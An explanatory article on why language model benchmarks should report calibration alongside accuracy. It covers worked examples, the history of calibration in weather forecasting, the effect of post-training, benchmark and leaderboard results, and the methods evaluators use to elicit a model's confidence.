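# Reporting calibration alongside accuracy in language model benchmarks

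## What calibration measures that accuracy does not

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a language model is in its answers and how often those answers are right. A model that is 70% confident in each of a thousand answers is calibrated if about 700 of them are correct. Researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. The headline result is nearly always accuracy. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items. A lucky guess therefore raises accuracy as much as a correct answer the model had good reason to be confident in.

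Measuring calibration takes two inputs for each question, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. One is the correctness label, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which accuracy needs anyway. The other is the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. There are several ways to get that number out of a model, and they do not always agree, but the definition of calibration is the same for all of them:

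$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose that models A, B and C each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. They tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, even if they assign different levels of confidence to their answers.

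| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% on 80 answers, 40% on 20 | 99% on all 100 | 80% on all 100 |
| Right answers | 72 of the 80, 8 of the 20 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence gap | 0 | +19 points | 0 |
| Answers at 85% or above | 80, with 8 errors | 100, with 20 errors | none |

A is calibrated because it is right on 72 of the 80 answers it gives 90% confidence and 8 of the 20 it gives 40%. C is also calibrated because it gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. B gives every answer 99% confidence but is also right 80% of the time, so its confidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) is 19 percentage points. A model is overconfident if this gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative. If B had given every answer 70% confidence, it would have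 been underconfident by 10 points.

A model can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence equals its accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might answer 50 questions with 90% confidence and get 35 right, then answer another 50 with 70% confidence and get 45 right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but it is 20 points overconfident on the first set and 20 points underconfident on the second.

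A user who has time to check only 20 of the 100 answers would, with A, check the 20 at 40% confidence, 12 of which are wrong. B and C each give all their answers the same confidence, so the user can only pick 20 at random and will catch 4 errors on average. Another user might be unable to check any answers and act only on those with confidence of 85% or more. That user would act on 80 answers from A, with 8 errors, all 100 from B, with 20 errors, and none from C.

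What A has and C lacks is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the same example with a confidence of 0.6 on every answer and 60% of answers right: perfect calibration, no discrimination. This bears on a common argument for calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable, because the one whose confidence tracks its correctness flags its errors. That is true of a model like A. It is not true of C, which meets their definition of calibration in full and flags nothing. (They acknowledge such cases themselves, with a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time.)

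Discrimination is rarely sharp enough for filtering to remove errors without also removing right answers. The 85% cutoff halves A's error rate from 20% to 10%, but it discards 8 right answers along with 12 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and found that reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Their simulated model had discrimination near the low end of the range they found in published work on factual questions. At the high end, about 28% of the right answers were still lost.

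A user needs more than discrimination to choose a confidence cutoff such as 85%. Suppose A had reported 99% confidence where it reported 90%, and 95% where it reported 40%. Its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but all 100 answers would now clear the cutoff, including 20 errors. A user with a long record of graded answers from the model could learn to raise the cutoff to 97%. A user without one has to take the reported confidence at face value, and can know the error rate in advance only if the model is calibrated.

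In real models too, accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the correctness label, so lower is better. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the most accurate, with 82.7% right, but both models' Brier scores round to 0.103, so this comparison shows very little. A human volunteer, with one minute per question and internet access, provides a more informative comparison, getting only 70.5% right but still scoring 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among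 four options with 25% confidence in every guess. The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so none of these figures measures calibration alone, but an accuracy table would not show them.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has two points on the diagonal, at 40% and 90%, and model C has one, at 80%. Model B has a single point at 99% confidence and 80% accuracy, which is 19 percentage points below the diagonal.

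Language models usually produce many different confidence values, and most of these values have too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. Evaluators therefore group the answers into bins, for example ten bins of equal width, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The most common single-number measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute difference between each bin's accuracy and average confidence, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

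A basic reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. If A's proportions were reversed, so that it gave 90% confidence to 20 answers and 40% to 80, and it stayed calibrated at both levels, it would get 18 plus 32 questions right, an accuracy of 50%. Its reliability diagram would not change. Some researchers therefore print a histogram of the confidence values next to the diagram.

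### Origins in weather forecasting

The idea comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the complaint that scoring systems encouraged forecasters to predict whatever would score well instead of what they expected. The paper proposed that forecasters give probabilities and be scored on the squared distance between those probabilities and what happened. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier also warned, in a point that applies to model C, that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since that also depends on how often they fall near 0 or 1. By 1977 Murphy and Winkler had shown that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Dawid (1982),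 in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, cites that result and gives what became a standard definition: a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events with a forecast probability of 30% occur in the long run. Dawid also noted that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated.

Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and attach a probability to the category they choose. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way choices. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, an older five-layer network called LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%.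 A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues also found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on separate data. It cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.26% and left its predicted categories, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Later work showed that more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated, even before any correction.

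### A property of a set of answers

Calibration applies to a set of answers rather than to any single answer, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call it a "population-level property". A gets 8 of its 80 answers at 90% confidence wrong, as a calibrated model should, so one wrong answer at that confidence does not show that A is miscalibrated. If all 80 had been right, A would have been underconfident on them. When a model's 90% confidence is calibrated, the user can expect about one in ten of those answers to be wrong but cannot tell which ones.

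Calibration also depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about history and 50 about chemistry, and C gets 48 of the history questions and 32 of the chemistry questions right. Its accuracy is 96% on history, where it is underconfident by 16 points, and 64% on chemistry, where it is overconfident by 16 points. C is calibrated only on the even mixture, so a benchmark with a larger share of chemistry questions would give the same model a worse calibration score.

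The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. On a single benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without direct access to the facts, such as the color of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these "unknowable" questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance rate with four options, but guessed right more often than that. The benchmark has 50 questions of each of its four types, and a different balance would have changed every model's overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

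Measured calibration also depends on how the questions were chosen. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated on any long series of days, as long as each day is chosen using only what was known before the outcome. The guarantee fails if the choice can depend on the outcome. If only dry days are chosen, any forecast that gave rain a chance will look too high. Similarly, if a benchmark builder keeps only the questions that a certain model got wrong, that model's confidence in its answers will look too high.

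Even if the 100 questions were selected fairly, they are a sample. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to calibration. A was right on exactly 72 of the 80 answers it gave at 90% confidence, which is 90% of them. From this, an evaluator can estimate how often A would be right at that confidence on other similar questions, but the estimate has a margin of error.

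## The case for reporting calibration, and who reports it now

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense published an argument for routinely reporting calibration. They say good ways of measuring it have existed for years, but few people outside the specialty use them. New benchmarks usually come with leaderboards that show only accuracy, and new translation systems with only a score for translation quality. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score beside the main one, and major leaderboards to add a column for it. They also want peer reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a methodological gap, much like omitting basic training settings.

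### The argument for routine reporting

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that people trust a model more when it sounds sure, so they tend to act on confident mistakes and double-check hesitant correct answers. Their examples are legal research, where leading models have cited invented court decisions without any sign of doubt, and medical questions, where a layperson cannot easily spot a wrong dosage. Increasingly, nobody reads the output. In a chain of AI agents, where one component plans, another looks things up and another acts, the system uses confidence to choose between going ahead, asking the user and stopping, so one component's overconfident mistake becomes the next one's input.

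Much of this concerns how sure the text sounds, which is not quite what a calibration score measures. If an evaluator asks a model for a percentage and scores that, the score applies to a number most users never see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recognize the problem and ask evaluators to state which confidence signal they are testing.

AI researchers rely on models' confidence too. They use models to grade other models' answers, write training data and choose which examples to keep, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that miscalibration harms all three. The argument is clearest for filtering, because a researcher who keeps every example with confidence above 90% will let in too many errors if the model is overconfident. It is weaker for grading, because if a model grader returns only a verdict, its mistakes can bias a ranking but its confidence has no effect.

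They also argue that reporting calibration takes little extra work. The multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks that fill most model reports already supply the correctness label. They say that most benchmarks also provide the confidence, which is an overstatement. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, commercial providers often withhold the probabilities a model computes internally, so an outside evaluator usually has to change the prompt to ask for a number. That is still not much work, since ConfidenceBench does it by adding one paragraph to the end of each question.

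Calibration is harder to measure for free-form writing because many different answers can be acceptable, and researchers have not agreed on how to define a model's confidence in an essay or the essay's correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want work on that problem to continue without delaying calibration reporting on easier tasks.

The last part of the argument is that "training optimizes what we measure", and developers mostly do not measure calibration, so it gets worse as they tune models for other things.

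### What post-training does to calibration

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes the model, often through reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and produce responses that people or automatic graders rate highly.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, compared the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before and 0.074 after. Both figures are probably lower than an ECE based only on the model's chosen answers would be, because OpenAI plotted the probability of all four options for each question. Giving a low probability to obviously wrong options lowers the ECE under that method.

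Researchers have since found the same pattern in small open models, where they can separate the training steps. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The first had only pre-training, and the second also had supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The third added direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the response that people preferred out of a pair. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. According to the paper, this is because pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both reward a model for giving each possible output its true probability, and preference optimization does not.

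The damage also seems to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored calibration in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, without fixing the confidence itself.

The chat format may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the model's effect from the format's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute some of the problem to the format, because a tuned model is significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when the same answer comes from the user.

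There is good evidence that common forms of post-training can damage calibration. There is much less evidence that this happens because nobody measures calibration, or that reporting it on leaderboards would stop the damage. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration and published the decline when it released the model. Public scores might push developers to improve calibration, but none of these studies tests that. Developers could also game the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as model C did in the earlier example.

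### Whether accuracy already predicts calibration

A separate calibration column would add little if the most accurate models were always the best calibrated. ConfidenceBench can be used to test this. It includes multi-step calculations as well as the spatial, exact-wording and "unknowable" questions described earlier, and each of the 15 models answered the whole set three times. The prompt asked for a letter from A to D and a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored refusals and unreadable responses as random answers with 25% confidence, so that a model could not look better calibrated by refusing the hard questions.

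These are the results for six of the models and the human volunteer:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

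Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost equally accurate, but Gemini's ECE is about twice as high, a difference many times larger than the variation between runs. At the top of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's ECE is only 0.017 higher than Opus 4.6's, and Gemini 3.1's ECE varied by about that much between runs. GPT-5 Standard has the lowest ECE, but by a margin far too small to matter.

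Across all 15 models, ranking by accuracy gives roughly the same order as ranking by Brier score or ECE. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.9 between accuracy and Brier score and about 0.8 between accuracy and ECE. However, an accuracy table would not have shown how large the errors in confidence were, or that they differed by a factor of two between two models with 69% accuracy.

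The five models with Brier scores worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875 were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this baseline. For example, a model that gets 60% of answers right and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. ECE is stronger evidence of poor calibration, and for these five models it runs from 0.124 to 0.344.

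One person wrote all of the benchmark's questions, in English, and chose the four types to provoke different kinds of failure, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary use. The questions are private, so outsiders cannot audit them. The human comparison rests on one volunteer who took the test once. That volunteer got 28% of the "unknowable" questions right, which is close to chance. The stronger models did clearly better than chance on them, which suggests that the answer options contained clues to the correct answers.

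### A broader version of the case

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, published in November, argue that miscalibration is a common thread in failures that researchers usually study separately. They distinguish four kinds:

- Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to match a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.
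- Semantic miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness.
- Distributional miscalibration is a narrowing of the range of valid responses, as when a model's stories keep falling back on the same clichés.
- Metacognitive miscalibration is a misjudgment by the model of its own competence. It might spend nearly a thousand tokens on 2+3, or answer from memory when it should look something up.

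Only the semantic kind is calibration in the sense defined earlier. The others need a different standard, which is hard to set for distributional miscalibration because someone has to decide how varied a model's stories should be. Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal" and say that miscalibration need not be the sole root cause of these failures. But in answering the objection that the four are separate problems with separate remedies, they argue that all four share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". Their evidence better supports the weaker, diagnostic claim. A model could plausibly overuse the number 7 for one reason and invent a legal citation for another.

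Their practical requests do not depend on the broader theory. They ask for ECE or Brier scores alongside accuracy in every benchmark evaluation, and for measures of diversity on creative tasks. They want agent benchmarks to compare an agent's confidence with whether it completed the whole task, and conference reviewers to ask how a model's calibration compares with that of baseline models. At a minimum, they want developers to resume publishing calibration curves in their model reports, so that readers can see how much calibration a model lost in post-training.

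They consider the objection that better models will fix the problem without anyone measuring it. In reply, they cite a study by Cao and colleagues of models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which the larger ones were no better calibrated. But that study examined how errors build up as a model generates text, which is a different question from whether its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. ConfidenceBench gives the objection some support. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score, and GPT-5 scored better at standard or high reasoning effort than at low. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

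Another objection is that users like direct answers and find hedging unhelpful. Hu and colleagues answer that a company can decide separately what to show its users. An application might use a confidence percentage to send doubtful cases to a person without ever displaying it, but this works well only if the percentage is calibrated. This seems right to me, though it supports calibration only in systems that use confidence, and some applications never will.

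### What developers publish

Developers have largely stopped publishing calibration results since GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the nine includes calibration results, though all include results on dozens of benchmarks. The researchers describe the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

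Hu and colleagues reviewed 29 documents from ten developers, from GPT-4V in 2023 to GPT-5.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in 2026, and also found no calibration metrics. Four documents appear in both reviews, so together the reviews cover 34 different documents. Hu and colleagues' list omits Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, among others, although they describe it as every major frontier release since GPT-4. Neither review covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 or other models from later in 2026, so the newest system cards may include calibration metrics.

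Secrecy cannot explain the whole pattern. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models in these reviews have downloadable weights, so their developers would reveal nothing secret by publishing a reliability diagram. A lack of suitable tests doesn't explain it either. OpenAI's 2024 study introducing SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy and found every model overconfident. Hu and colleagues note that some of the later model reports include SimpleQA results, but only for factual accuracy.

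### Leaderboards

When it launched in 2022, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) measured calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Stanford's slimmer general leaderboards, HELM Lite in 2023 and HELM Capabilities in 2025, rank models by task performance and leave calibration out. Hu and colleagues cite HELM as a step in the right direction, which is true of the original version.

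Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) does report calibration. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees, wrote the questions, and the organizers considered only those that leading models of the time had failed. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short, checkable answers. Models are prompted to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and the organizers report RMS calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight models. The most accurate got 13.4% right, and the calibration errors ranged from 73% to 89%.

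The current leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 55 entries, ranked by accuracy. Each accuracy score has a 95% confidence interval, typically about two percentage points either way near the top. The calibration errors have no intervals. Two entries are missing a calibration error, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ranks fourth with 46.1% accuracy.

A ranking by accuracy can hide large differences in calibration. The second and third entries got 46.50% and 46.44% of the questions right, a difference far inside the margin of error, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. A model with 46% accuracy would have a calibration error of 51% if it gave every answer 97% confidence. The second-placed model's average confidence can be no higher than about 67%.

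Across the leaderboard, calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises. The ten least accurate entries have errors between 76% and 89%, while those in the top ten with a reported figure range from 20% to 57%. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that always states 90% confidence has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy if it gets more answers right. But calibration errors still range from 34% to 71% among six neighboring entries with accuracies between 18% and 20.4%.

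A low calibration error does not necessarily mean that a model can tell which of its answers are right. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, investigated why OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34% on HLE when its predecessor o1 had 83%. They kept o3's answers but replaced its confidence in each one with a random number from 0 to 100. The error was then 36%, not significantly worse than with o3's own numbers. o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly across the range, which lowered its average confidence to 55% and reduced the error, but there was no strong visible relationship between its confidence and whether it was right. A reader who saw only the calibration errors would have taken the drop from o1 to o3 for a large improvement in self-knowledge.

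### The precedent in clinical prediction

Medical researchers have already tried to make calibration reporting routine. TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, such as formulas for a patient's risk of a heart attack, calls for reporting of model performance. Its explanatory paper recommends covering both calibration and discrimination. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) later reviewed 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression, an older statistical method. They found that 64 reported AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, but 56 did not address calibration at all. These studies date from the guideline's first years, and practice may have improved since. Still, they suggest that a published norm does little unless reviewers and editors enforce it, so the current proposals' request to reviewers matters more than the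 extra column.

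## How a model's confidence is obtained

A reviewer who asks for a calibration score also has to ask how the model's confidence was obtained. Evaluators commonly use one of five methods. These differ in how much compute and what access to the model they need, and they can give very different confidence values for the same answer.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Needs token probabilities | Extra cost per question |
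|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability the model gave to the answer it wrote | Yes | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the model to state a number | No | A few tokens |
| P(True) | Shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of "True" | Yes | One short request |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the question many times and counts how often the answers agree | No | A full response per sample |
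| Hedging | Has a second model rate how sure the prose sounds | No | One call to the second model |

### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer letter belongs and rescale them to add up to 1. If C then has the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer is C and its confidence is 46%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

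Free-text answers usually run to several tokens, and multiplying the probabilities penalizes length. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, but ten such tokens have only 0.35. Evaluators therefore often take the geometric mean, where x is the prompt, n is the number of tokens in the answer and y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

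Both answers now score 0.9. The formula removes the length penalty, but it still measures how predictable the wording was. If a model splits nearly all its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", either answer will score too low, because both name the same person.

The score also depends on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four question sets and scored each answer after different text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction, probably because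 a chat model given only a question tends to begin a full sentence, which makes a bare "Paris" improbable even if the sentence would almost certainly name Paris.

For many commercial models, outsiders cannot use token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, developers could request them only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove the request. Neither guide explains why, but providers have a reason to restrict access. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that outsiders can use these outputs to work out non-public details of a model, and even to detect some kinds of update.

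Even when a reasoning model's weights are public, its confidence is hard to measure from token probabilities, because it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Once the chain has reached "so the answer is C", the model gives the letter C a probability close to 1 whether or not the steps were sound. The alternative is to use probabilities from the whole chain, but in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to store and process full probability data for thousands of tokens per answer.

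### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes because the prompt asks for one. It works on any model that follows instructions. HLE and ConfidenceBench both use it. The HLE prompt, as Han and colleagues give it, asks for a response in three parts:

1. `Explanation: {your explanation for your final answer}` comes first, so the model has already argued for its answer by the time it rates it.
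2. `Exact Answer: {your succinct, final answer}` is the part that the grader marks.
3. `Confidence: {your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer}` supplies the number for the calibration error.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that reasoning models were better calibrated on average than the others. The evidence so far goes against the concern of Khanmohammadi and colleagues that reasoning step by step can make a model overconfident in its conclusion even when the logic is flawed.

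Other studies word the request differently. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 33 models for a number from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). Taken literally, this is not a probability scale, because a pure guess among four options should get 25, as in ConfidenceBench's prompt. This matters little in Cacioli's study, which measures only discrimination and so uses only the order of the numbers, but an ECE computed from the same answers would be hard to interpret.

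The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) replaces the percentage with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a variant in which the model gives several guesses, each with a probability, so that it has to consider alternatives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several wordings and scales and found that larger models' confidence varied less across them.

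A model's stated confidence can also vary when the wording of the prompt stays the same. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), models rated their confidence repeatedly on the same question. Claude's ratings had an average standard deviation of about 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and about 13 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

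### P(True), repeated sampling and hedging

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The evaluator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. In principle, this avoids splitting confidence between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", since both answers are true. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on closed models that don't provide them.

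Researchers calculate a model's confidence in different ways. Steyvers and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "True" and "False" to add up to 1. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the unscaled probability of "True". If a model gives 0.5 to "True", 0.1 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, its confidence is 83% by the first method and 50% by the second.

Repeated sampling measures confidence without asking the model to state it. The evaluator asks the same question, say, ten times, and if seven responses give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. Han and colleagues note that an earlier study found this better calibrated than stated percentages on SimpleQA, but they say it takes 100 times the compute on hard reasoning benchmarks. The evaluator also has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. A more basic weakness is that a firm misconception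 will produce the same wrong answer every time, which this method scores as 100% confidence.

Of the five methods, hedging is the closest to what people read. Tao and colleagues had a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how much uncertainty each response conveyed with words such as "probably" and "might". On MMLU-Pro, they found that this gave better calibration and discrimination than token probabilities or stated numbers. However, their prompt combined the numeric and hedging formats, so the hedges may differ from those a model writes unprompted. Some of the discrimination was also accidental, because small models often ignored the required format, and Maverick tended to rate those responses, many of which were wrong, as highly uncertain.

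### This answer, or this question

A confidence number can describe the chance that a particular answer is right, or the chance that the model will answer the question correctly on any given attempt. The two can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues use "response calibration" for confidence's agreement with the correctness of a particular answer, and "capability calibration" for its agreement with the model's success rate on the question.

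Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the year of an event 100 times. The model answers 1912, which is correct, 60 times and 1921 the other 40 times. If the evaluator draws a response that says 1921, the ideal confidence in that answer is 0%, but the ideal confidence in the model's ability to answer the question is still 60%.

Yang and colleagues prove how the two are related under the Brier score. If a model gives a question the same confidence s whichever answer it produces, and its success rate on that question is μ, then

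$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(s-c)^2\right]}_{\text{scored on single answers}} = \underbrace{(s-\mu)^2}_{\text{scored on the success rate}} + \underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{randomness of the answers}}$$

where c is the correctness label of a single answer. In the example, a confidence of 0.6 scores a perfect 0 against the success rate but an average of 0.24 against single answers. The only way to reduce the 0.24 is to give 1912 a higher confidence than 1921, which requires the model to judge the answer it has just produced.

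Yang and colleagues estimated a model's success rate on each question from 100 responses. Among the TriviaQA questions that Olmo-3-7B got wrong in a single response, its success rates ranged from 0 to 1.

The timing of the request affects whether a confidence number describes the model's specific answer or its success rate on the question. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before any reasoning can reflect only the question, while confidence stated afterwards can also reflect the reasoning and the answer. In the HLE format, the model states its confidence in its answer. Repeated sampling is closer to measuring the success rate, so Tao and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

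The better target depends on the use. A person deciding whether to act on an answer needs confidence in that answer, while a company deciding how many attempts to pay for needs the success rate. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.15. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reduced the error to 0.01. Running a probe takes less compute than generating a single token, but probes require access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers to train on.

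A benchmark that grades one response per question should normally score confidence in that response, so that accuracy and calibration describe the same answers. Evaluators can largely remove the difference between confidence in that response and confidence across the responses a model might give by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, as Cacioli did. This isn't possible with every model, since GPT-6.2 no longer accepts a temperature setting.

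### How much the method moves the score

Changing the method can change which model looks better. Yang and colleagues asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, without showing them an answer. They collected one number as a stated probability and another from the probability of "Yes" in a yes-or-no version of P(True). These are the Brier scores, measured against success rates, on a verified version of SimpleQA:

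| | Stated probability | P(True), yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.274 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.467 | 0.601 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.189 | 0.600 |

Random confidence values would score about 0.31 for each model. With stated probabilities, gpt-oss-20b scores best of the three, but with P(True), Olmo scores best by far and gpt-oss-20b scores much worse than random.

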